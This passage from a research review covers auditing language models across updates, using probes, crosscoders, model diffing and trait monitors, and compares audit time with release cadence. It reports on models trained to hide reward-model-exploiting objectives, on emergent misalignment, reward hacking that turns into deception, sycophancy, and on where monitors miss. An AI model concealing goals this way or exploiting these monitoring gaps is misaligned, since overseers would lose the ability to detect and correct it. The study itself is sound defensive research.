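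*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a frozen probe used as a training signal can stop working on the trained model, while a refitted probe still works.

So quantization alone has little effect on a detector's ranking, and the same is often true of a preference-training step on a finished chat model. Turning a base model into a chat model can make the threshold unreliable, and fine-tuning on safety or privacy can make both the threshold and the ranking unreliable. A new release of a chat model could fall in either group, as the four in the table did, and you can't tell which from its version number.

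### When the probe works but the model answers differently

A probe can also stay accurate while its finding becomes less important because the model has begun to use the same information differently. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, comparing probes with the models' own answers about whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering their d′ by 0.34 on average.

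Post-training helped on another task, in which Laubrock asked models whether statements such as "X is not Y" were true. Probes could detect whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until after post-training.

For the authorship task, Laubrock also located the change within two models whose developers had published the intermediate stages. The text affects a model's answer mainly through the tokens that follow it, which contain the question and the cue to answer. From the middle layers onwards, copying the activations of those later tokens from one stage into another transferred the change in answers, while copying the activations of the text itself did not. An auditor whose probe read only the text's activations would have seen little sign of the change.

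The same thing happened in the toy model when its last weight changed. A probe can support an audit's claim that the model represents a request as forbidden, but not the further claim that the model will therefore refuse it.

### Checking a probe after an update

Resetting a threshold requires only harmless prompts, so it can't show whether a probe still recognises harmful ones. To check that, an auditor needs a labelled set of harmful and harmless prompts that nobody used to train the probe or the model. The set should include harmless prompts that sound harmful, because Tsatsos's probes did worst on those. The auditor also needs access to the new version's activations.

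The test takes little computing. The auditor runs each prompt once through the old version and once through the new one, without generating an answer, and compares the AUC, the false-alarm rate at the current threshold, and the share of harmful prompts detected. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUC near 0.9 has a margin of error of about 0.03, which is small enough to notice most serious losses. Checking a 1% false-alarm rate takes more data. A detector with that rate should raise about ten false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but chance could easily produce anything from four to sixteen, so only a rate that had roughly doubled would stand out.

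If AUC has stayed the same but the false-alarm rate has changed, resetting the threshold is enough. If AUC has fallen, the auditor can fit a new probe on half of the labelled set and test it on the other half. In a sample of Duan's cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was usually still there in a slightly different direction. Post-training doesn't always make that information harder to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for truth made fewer errors on every post-trained version of OLMo-3 than on the base model, regardless of how many training labels were used.

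Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old. This fixed the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried similar maps, the false-alarm rate was often still wrong. One type of map left it off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 of their tests, and another type did so in 13. An auditor who repairs a probe this way still has to measure the false-alarm rate afterwards.

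### Probes for deception and goals

An auditor can reuse one labelled set across many versions if the labels don't depend on the model. For example, a prompt that asks for help with a poisoning is harmful whichever model receives it, and the truth of a statement and the authorship of a text don't change with the model either. But whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, and a new version will give different answers, so the auditor has to collect and label deception examples again.

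Deception probes also generalise poorly to new types of lie, even when the model stays the same. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie a probe was trained on and 0.67 on other types, in three models with up to 72 billion parameters. Post-training may make probes generalise even less well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred between ordinary truth and sycophancy much better in base models than in chat models. A probe refitted to the new version may therefore detect one kind of lie but miss another that the old probe would have caught.

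There is little direct evidence about updates. In its survey of earlier work, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, probes still worked on the kind of material they were trained on, but deception probes got worse on other material. It also reports that probes trained on lies told under instruction worked on one model fine-tuned to deceive without being asked, but failed on another.

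*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to following a probe of a model's own state through several versions. It tracks the direction that indicates whether Olmo models are being tested. Between the base model and the post-trained versions, this direction turned by about 44° in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34° in the 32-billion one. Across the later stages of post-training, it turned by less than 4°. This fits the pattern for harmfulness probes, but the paper compares only directions, and Tsatsos showed that an angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

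No published study appears to have trained a probe for a model's goals, or for unprompted deception, on one release of a commercial model and tested it on the next. The main obstacle is that nobody knows the right labels. Researchers could avoid this problem by deliberately planting goals in models, using a method from Nutter and colleagues. The method trains a change to the weights once, on the base model, and then adds it to later checkpoints to plant the same behaviour in each. A goal probe that failed to carry over between these versions would be unlikely to do better on a real update. Success would be weaker evidence, because a goal planted by the same weight change each time is probably easier to track than one that a company's own training has altered.

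## Can an auditor check only what an update changed?

Rechecking an old probe or dictionary shows whether an old finding still holds, but it can miss anything the update introduced, because nobody built a probe for it. Much of the new model may be the same as before, so model diffing takes less work than examining the whole model. In model diffing, the auditor compares the internals of the two versions and studies only what differs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) likens this to the way programmers review the changed lines of a program instead of rereading all of it.

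### The inheritance argument

The case for an incremental audit has two premises: that an audit correctly found version 0 sound, and that nothing relevant to that finding changed between version 0 and version 1. If both are true, the finding also holds for version 1, and the same reasoning can extend it to version 2.

An auditor can reasonably hope to check only what an update changed, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) therefore expect the effects of fine-tuning to be limited in scope and easier to explain than a whole model. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic has already used diffing on a commercial model, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how behaviour linked to test awareness emerged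 during training.

The second premise covers more than new concepts, because an update can also make an old concept active more often or change its effect on later layers. When post-training changed only the last weight of the toy model, for example, comparing the activations a and b would not have revealed the change. In a large model, such a change would appear in a later layer or in the output, but most of the experiments described below compared only one layer.

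### One dictionary for two versions

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder computes one set of feature values f for the pair. Each feature j has two directions, u_j in the old model and v_j in the new one, so the reconstructions are

ĥ_old = Σ f_j u_j + b_old

ĥ_new = Σ f_j v_j + b_new.

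The original version minimises the loss

L = ‖h_old − ĥ_old‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third, weighted by λ, reduces the number of active features by penalizing each feature's strength and the lengths of its two directions.

A feature that only the new model uses should have a u_j of about zero length. To find such features, researchers calculate

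R_j = ½ (1 + (‖v_j‖ − ‖u_j‖) / max(‖v_j‖, ‖u_j‖)),

which is 1 for a feature found only in the new model, 0 for one found only in the old model, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. An auditor could then study the features with R_j above, say, 0.9 and ignore the rest.

Minder and colleagues showed that this list can be badly wrong, because the third term of the loss makes shared concepts look new in two ways. They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the new model's activations and 0.15 to the old model's, and λ is 0.4. For each model, training pushes the feature's contribution p towards the value that minimises (c − p)² + λp, where c is the concept's true contribution. The minimum is at p = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. The feature therefore contributes 0.8 in the new model and nothing in the old one, so R_j is 1 even though the old model had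 the concept.

The second artefact is "latent decoupling". Suppose both models represent refusal equally strongly. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, or with two features that are always active together, one with a direction only in the old model and the other only in the new model. The loss is the same either way, so training does not favour the shared feature. The researchers found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

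They tested for both artefacts on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature that looked new, they measured how well its direction in the chat model could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed this test. A crosscoder with a BatchTopK rule did much better. This rule keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, so it has no penalty that shrinks directions, and two features for one concept take up two of the limited places. Most of the features it listed as new were specific to the chat model, including features for false statements by the user and for several reasons to refuse.

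An auditor also needs to know how much of the change the dictionary leaves out. To measure this, Minder and colleagues added the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. This closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions. When they instead supplied only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, they closed slightly more of the gap over full responses. The dictionary did better on the first few tokens of an answer, closing 78% of the gap, but a clean list of new features would still have left out much of what chat training did.

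The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different places. This is a serious limitation if fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing features, as Galichin and colleagues propose.

### Reserving features for the differences

Crosscoders tend to overlook small changes. A feature that is active on one token in ten thousand hardly affects the reconstruction error, so training spends the available features on concepts that both models use all the time. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the versions and add a loss term for the difference itself:

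L_Δ = ‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ f_j (v_j − u_j)‖²,

where the sum covers only the reserved features. Shared features cannot reduce this term, so the reserved ones have to explain what changed. Part of the training text consists of answers that the two models wrote to ordinary prompts, which brings out differences that generic text might not.

The researchers tested the method on ten "model organisms", models of 1 to 9 billion parameters deliberately trained to have a known, unusual behaviour. Some had learned false facts about cake baking or a vote on abortion in Kansas, some gave reckless advice, one concealed a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three reserved features most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if the effects of steering with a feature and the texts that most strongly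 activated it linked it to the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier design that sets aside shared features succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four.

Ten out of ten is limited evidence, because a method that misses a quarter of such behaviours would still find all ten about 6% of the time. The researchers also knew what each model had been trained to do, and by default they included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. In a fairer test, they gave another AI model the top texts and steered answers without naming the topic. It scored well on secret words, false facts and reckless advice but less well on the love of cats.

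They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which tests whether the method finds differences where none exist. The reserved features had almost equal lengths in both copies, and none had a systematic effect on behaviour. This check is as important as the ten successes for an auditor who hopes to report that nothing changed.

A newly pretrained model needs a different design. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It forces the model A features to have zero length in model B, and the model B features to have zero length in model A. The models can have different architectures and split text into different tokens, as long as the researchers match up the passages.

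The researchers applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the features for each model. One Qwen feature controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers added the feature and a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. A Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. The researchers had expected political differences, but they were surprised to find, in a second comparison, a feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they added enough of it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

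The results depended on how the crosscoder was trained. Across five runs with different random seeds or numbers of reserved features, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American one in four, while some narrower political features appeared in only two or three. Most of the features assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method for screening and following up with steering and other tests. The method also performed poorly in preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, the case closest to a product update.

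### Subtracting one version from the other

Some changes are conspicuous enough for an auditor to find without a dictionary. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into words and also used them to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false baking facts, the words included "Culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with baking instructions.

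The researchers gave these readouts to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. Other agents could only chat with the two models. The test covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Identified the general topic or behaviour | Identified specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
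| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that a model's internals can reveal what a moderate amount of questioning does not. But the researchers mainly warn about the test models. When every training example is about the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by leaning towards that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. The method detects that constant lean. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. When the researchers mixed the false-fact documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, none of the agents could still reliably identify the topic, although two of the three models tested still learned the false facts fairly well. A company's post-training is much more like this mixture than like 40,000 documents about one subject.

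Other methods may cope better with mixed training. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, and can separate two topics when a model has been fine-tuned on both, though an ordinary update may combine dozens. *SAE on activation differences* describes training a dictionary directly on the differences between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It found features for role-play, for expressing uncertainty, and for suppressing a particular phrasing. Features that suppress behaviour matter to an auditor because an update can do harm by removing a restraint as well as by adding a behaviour. Nobody can yet rank these methods because their published success rates come from different tasks and scoring rules, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

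In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) made one of the few published comparisons of two real product versions, using only the versions' answers. They sent 1,000 prompts from real users to the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and to a newer preview, then used AI models to summarise how the answers differed. They found undocumented increases in the share of answers with tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%, and with typeset equations, from 5.2% to 11.1%. The same methods failed on a test model that had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption hardly ever showed in its answers. The methods instead detected side effects of the training, which had made the answers shorter and less accurate. Real updates probably bring many such harmless or incidental differences, and an auditor would have to sort through them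 to find one that mattered.

### An old feature that grew stronger

Narrow training can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A copy trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

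They compared the copies with the original using an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased after fine-tuning, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers.

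So the direction already existed in GPT-4o, and fine-tuning made it more active. An auditor who looked only for new features would have missed it. A sound incremental audit also has to check for changes in how strongly old features are active, which a fixed dictionary can measure if it still fits the new version.

The feature also gave an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when the bad share reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

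Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this audit was fairly easy. They already knew about the bad behaviour and had prompts that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they repeated the ranking using only the text of the fine-tuning examples instead of those prompts, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that had increased most. But an auditor would have had to interpret those features to find it, and the researchers don't know how well the later steering step would work without a known behaviour to test. A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), shortens the list by cancelling out features that increase only because of the training topic, but its researchers still chose the final features by hand.

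### Tracking chosen traits

If an auditor knows which traits matter, measuring them directly is simpler. One way is to use persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 and later applied to Mythos Preview. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the procedure starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. It produces one group of answers that show the trait and another that don't, then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Researchers can use the resulting direction to steer or monitor a model.

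In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) track seven such directions at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They find each direction d in the original model by contrasting instructions that encourage the trait with instructions that discourage it. They then run 115 neutral prompts through the original and through each later snapshot, average the activations at one layer, and calculate

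change in trait = (h̄_new − h̄_old) · d.

A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

The researchers tested the monitor on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on three datasets that the monitor had not learned from. Of 468 snapshots, 217 were above the 6% line. The monitor missed four of those and raised five false alarms on the other 251. A single persona vector for "evil" missed eight and raised 64 false alarms. The monitor also distinguished dangerous training from harmless training on the same questions, even though harmless training sometimes moved the seven measurements nearly as far.

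Its accuracy depended on conditions staying close to those in which it was calibrated.

| Test | Dangerous snapshots missed |
|---|---|
| Same models, fine-tuned with LoRA as in calibration | 1.8% |
| Same models, all weights fine-tuned | about 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, without recalibration | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after recalibration | 16.4% |

Phi-4, another model with 14 billion parameters, needed no such repair. Nobody has tested the monitor on reinforcement learning, which was central to the GPT-4o update. Of 24 training runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the behavioural test in only four, at the same snapshot in sixteen, and later in four.

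### What would a sycophancy direction have shown before the GPT-4o update?

Two of these works cite the April 2025 update as a reason to develop model diffing, and Jiralerspong and Bricken write that diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the sycophancy before release. No analysis of the update's internals appears to have been published. OpenAI's account contains none, and outsiders cannot do one because they don't have the model's weights from before or after the update. We can therefore only infer what diffing would have shown.

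The test itself would have been easy to run. OpenAI could have derived a sycophancy direction from the GPT-4o snapshot then in use, run the same prompts through that snapshot and the proposed replacement, and compared the scores. Such directions exist in smaller models. Jiralerspong and Bricken found one in Llama, translated it into Qwen's activations with their crosscoder, and used it to make both models similarly sycophantic. None of the crosscoder's 131,072 features matched the direction closely (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so an auditor who only read a list of features might not have found one for sycophancy.

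The score would probably have risen, because users could see the change within days and it affected many kinds of conversation. But the rise might not have alarmed anyone. Earlier updates to GPT-4o's personality may have moved the score too, so OpenAI would have needed the scores for those updates to judge whether this one was unusual. The 64 false alarms from the "evil" vector suggest that a single direction can easily mislead. Neutral prompts might also have understated the change, since a model may flatter people mainly when they share a plan or a grievance.

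A better comparison was probably possible. OpenAI had tested the update's components separately before combining them, so it may have had versions trained with and without the reward for user approval. Comparing the combined model with one that lacked this reward would have cancelled out much of the change due to fresher data and memory, just as the follow-up to Wang and colleagues' study cancels out the training topic.

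But anyone who thought to measure a sycophancy direction could also have written the behavioural test that OpenAI's launch process lacked. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, the internal and behavioural signals usually appeared together, so a behavioural test would probably have been enough for this update. Internal comparison has a clearer advantage when nobody has identified the problem in advance, or when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Even then, someone has to act on the result, and OpenAI launched this update despite its expert testers' doubts.

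### How errors build up over a series of updates

Checking only what an update changed relies on the original audit having been right. If that audit missed a flaw, examining the difference between the two versions won't reveal it, because both have it. Nghiem and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they started from a model that was already misaligned. A monitor calibrated on a sound model failed to detect the misalignment, and recalibrating the monitor did not make it reliable. An undetected flaw can also become more dangerous without changing, for instance if an update gives the model new abilities or a company gives it access to more tools.

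Even with a perfect first audit, small errors accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive updates carries a relevant change, and each comparison has a 5% chance of missing it, independently of the others. The chance that the auditor misses none is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If there was also a 10% chance that the original audit was wrong, the chance that the whole chain is sound falls to 54%. These figures are pessimistic in one respect, since many updates change nothing relevant. If on average only one update in five changes something relevant, the chance of missing no relevant change over ten updates is about 90%.

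A miss rate of 5% may be optimistic. The trait monitor did better than that under the conditions it was calibrated for, but much worse under others. The agents with activation differences failed on 9% of a set of models that were unusually easy to read. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 5% of relevant changes, researchers would have to test it on 59 realistic updates without a miss. No study described here used a real product update with a known internal flaw.

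The misses may not be independent, because a method that cannot detect a certain kind of change will probably miss it every time. In the extreme case, where the method catches either all ten changes or none, the chance of catching all ten stays at 95%, but the other 5% of the time the auditor passes ten bad updates in a row. Using two methods with different weaknesses, such as a crosscoder and a set of trait directions, would help more than running the same one twice.

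Small changes can also add up to a failure even when every comparison is accurate. In the toy model, the score for a deletion without permission is 1 plus the last weight, and the model goes ahead if the score is above zero. Suppose four successive updates raise that weight from −2 to −1.7, −1.4, −1.1 and −0.8. The score rises from −1 to −0.7, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, so the model deletes the files after the fourth update. An auditor who compares each version only with the previous one, and treats a shift of 0.3 as too small to matter, will approve all four updates.

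Comparing every new version with version 0, the last fully audited version, would show the total change and give the auditor another chance to catch anything missed earlier, since it is usually still there. The drawback is that distant versions differ in many more ways. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that an agent could still identify false facts planted in a chat model by comparing it with its original base model, so a strong, narrow change can stand out among all the changes made by post-training. The evidence is less encouraging for subtler changes. In a discussion of *SAE on activation differences*, one of the researchers said that the base and chat models had differed in too many ways, and that snapshots closer together would be easier to compare.

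## How does the time an audit takes compare with the time between releases?

An audit of a new version is most useful if it finishes while people are still using that version. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly replaced their leading models after seven to twelve weeks. Researchers took three days to find an objective that had been deliberately planted in a model, so some audits can finish well before the next release. It is much less clear how long an audit must run before people should trust its results.

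### How long a version lasts

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and Amazon's cloud service, AWS (2026). Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), gives only the month. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

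OpenAI's GPT-6 line includes a flagship model, Astra, and a cheaper one, Sol. Astra appeared on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and Sol on 22 September. A week later, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) reported the first upgrade to Sol. Both models moved to version 6.2 on 17 November.

| Version | Released in 2026 | Days until the next version |
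|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 49 |

The 75-day gap for Astra would have been shorter if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, but the company scrapped it after testing (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Five intervals are too few to show whether releases are speeding up. The gaps in OpenAI's previous generation were just as uneven. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, according to 9to5Mac.

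A version can also be in use for less or more time than it is the newest model. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of its 84 days as the newest model because of the US export controls. Mythos 5.1 stayed available after its replacement launched. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still lists it among the models that approved security teams can apply to use, so an audit of its weights remains relevant to those teams.

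According to the same page, when safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.2, most Claude applications send it to Opus 4.8 if it concerns cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if it concerns biology. An auditor of one product may therefore have to follow three sets of weights at once, each needing its own audit.

Some companies update their models far more often. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor releases a snapshot, records which suggestions users accept, trains on that record and releases the next snapshot. Releasing a snapshot and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. In March 2026, Cursor described a similar cycle of about five hours for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. A three-day audit of one Composer snapshot could therefore finish about 14 snapshots later. Each update probably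 changes the model only slightly, so an auditor would do better to measure how much the model has changed since the last full audit than to try to examine every snapshot.

### Three days to find a planted objective

The best-documented timed audit is an Anthropic experiment described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku an unusual aim and challenged other researchers to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. One such error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited the remaining errors, which it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general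 aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams that had not been told the model's objective had up to three days to investigate. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts through an API, and it did not find the objective.

This was a success for auditing, but the teams worked under favourable conditions. The winners could search the training data, which included the invented documents, so their success was not due to interpretability alone. An SAE was ready, so nobody had to spend part of the three days training one. Teams in an auditing game also have good reason to expect something to find, and they can stop once they have found it. An auditor of a commercial model who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was too short.

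Three days is therefore optimistic for a frontier model. No developer has published how much working time a full interpretability audit of a release takes, so some of the calculations below assume two weeks.

### What automation has sped up

AI agents can now do much of the searching. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave an agent the same puzzle as the human teams. The agent could question the model and look up SAE features. It identified the objective in 13% of its runs. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

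If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). But a person or another agent would still have to identify a correct report among the wrong or incomplete ones. The researchers in the experiment could score each report because they already knew the answer, which nobody would know in a real audit.

The 13% and 42% figures date from July 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work for days on loosely defined engineering tasks and to coordinate hundreds of subagents. A current agent would probably do better on the original puzzle, though an agent that is good at engineering may still fail to recognise a hidden aim.

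*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, consisting of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, which the models don't admit to when asked. The researchers gave an investigating agent different sets of tools. Some tools that extracted useful evidence when tested alone did little to help the agent, which either used them poorly or failed to draw the right conclusion from their results. The agent did best with tools that question the model in varied ways, and interpretability tools helped only in some cases. Behaviours that the researchers had planted using invented documents were easier to find than those planted using example conversations.

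That last result is a reason to be cautious about applying the three-day figure to other audits, because the model in Anthropic's game had learned about its objective from invented documents, while ordinary post-training relies heavily on examples and rewards.

Other tools make recorded activations faster to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so an auditor can ask it, for example, whether the model is hiding something. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found that oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had added to a model, even though their training included no activations from fine-tuned models. An oracle trained once might therefore work for several versions of a model, which would help auditors keep up with updates. However, the fine-tuning in these tests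 was narrower than a product update, and earlier work on activation differences showed that narrow changes are much easier to read.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic presented in May 2026, don't need labelled questions. One model describes an activation in text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. An auditor reads text instead of a list of features, which saves a good deal of labelling. The descriptions can include invented details, as with the activation verbalizer for Mythos Preview, so the auditor has to check important claims by other means.

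The computing cost of such agents is now modest. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, an investigation that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $24 ($16 for input and $8 for output). A thousand investigations would cost $24,000, not counting the cost of running the model under audit. The investigations can run at the same time, but a person who spends 15 minutes reading each of the thousand reports would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

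Another agent can discard most of the reports, but someone then has to check how often it discards reports it should have kept. People still decide which concerns to investigate, whether a feature's label fits, and whether a finding is serious enough to delay a release. Automation has sped up the search for evidence much more than it has sped up these judgements.

### Costs that come once and costs that come back

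Auditors spend part of an audit building tools. If those tools still work on the next version, the auditors don't have to build them again.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope projects show how much computing power and storage interpretability tools can require. The first, in 2024, provided more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2 models. It used about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Its developers stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained tools with more than a trillion parameters in total.

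Saving a model's activations takes a lot of storage. Suppose a model has 5,000 activations per token at each layer and researchers save each one in two bytes. The activations from a single layer then take up 100 terabytes for ten billion tokens of text. Recording three points in each of 60 layers takes 180 times as much, or 18 petabytes.

An auditor rarely needs all of that. The Gemma Scope teams were building tools for researchers with many different questions, while Anthropic's SAE for Mythos Preview covered one layer. In the example, covering one layer takes less than 1% of the storage, but the auditor then can't inspect computation that happens elsewhere in the model.

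Public tools can also arrive late. The first Gemma Scope came out about a month after Gemma 2, but Gemma Scope 2 came out about nine months after Gemma 3. Google's research priorities may explain much of that delay, so it doesn't show how fast anyone could build such tools. Still, an outside team that relies on published dictionaries may have to wait longer for them than a commercial model version lasts.

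If tools take F days to build and remain usable for m versions, and each version needs a further R days of work, the average time per version is

A = F/m + R.

Suppose building a dictionary takes ten days, and checking it, running the interventions and interpreting the results take another four. If the auditor needs a new dictionary every time, each audit takes 14 days. If one dictionary serves five versions, the first audit takes 14 days and the next four take four days each, for an average of six days.

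Evidence on dictionaries and probes suggests that this saving is often available within one line of post-trained models, provided the auditor rechecks the labels and thresholds. R includes that check and new steering experiments. A newly pretrained model may require all of F again.

Auditors can train a dictionary while the model is still training if the developer gives them an early snapshot. F then still requires money and computing power but adds little to the wait at the end.

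### How much of a version's life an audit covers

Suppose an audit starts on the day of release and takes A days, and the next version appears after T days. The audit then describes the newest model for a share of its life equal to

coverage = 1 − A/T,

or zero if A is at least as large as T. For an audit of 14 days and a version that lasts 69, coverage is 1 − 14/69, or about 80%. The table applies the formula to four of the intervals above.

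| Length of audit | 7 days (GPT-6 Sol) | 49 days (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 69 days (Fable 5.1) | 84 days (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 57% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| 14 days | 0% | 71% | 80% | 83% |
| 30 days | 0% | 39% | 57% | 64% |
| 60 days | 0% | 0% | 13% | 29% |

The formula assumes that the audit is right and that the company changes nothing relevant between releases. It also gives every day equal weight, which makes an audit carried out after release look more useful than it is. The uncovered days are always the first ones, when users have had the least time to discover faults. OpenAI began rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a Thursday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. A two-week audit starting with the rollout would have finished after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Even a three-day audit would have finished at about the time OpenAI could already see the problem.

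Hiring more auditors gets results sooner only if they shorten each audit. If an audit takes 14 days, one team can examine a new version every two weeks. A second team working separately doubles the number of versions the company can examine, but each result still arrives 14 days after its model's release. Extra teams are useful when a company has several product lines. Three lines that each release a new version every 49 days need 3 × 14/49, or about 86%, of one team's time. A fourth line raises this to 114%, so a single team would fall further behind with every round of releases.

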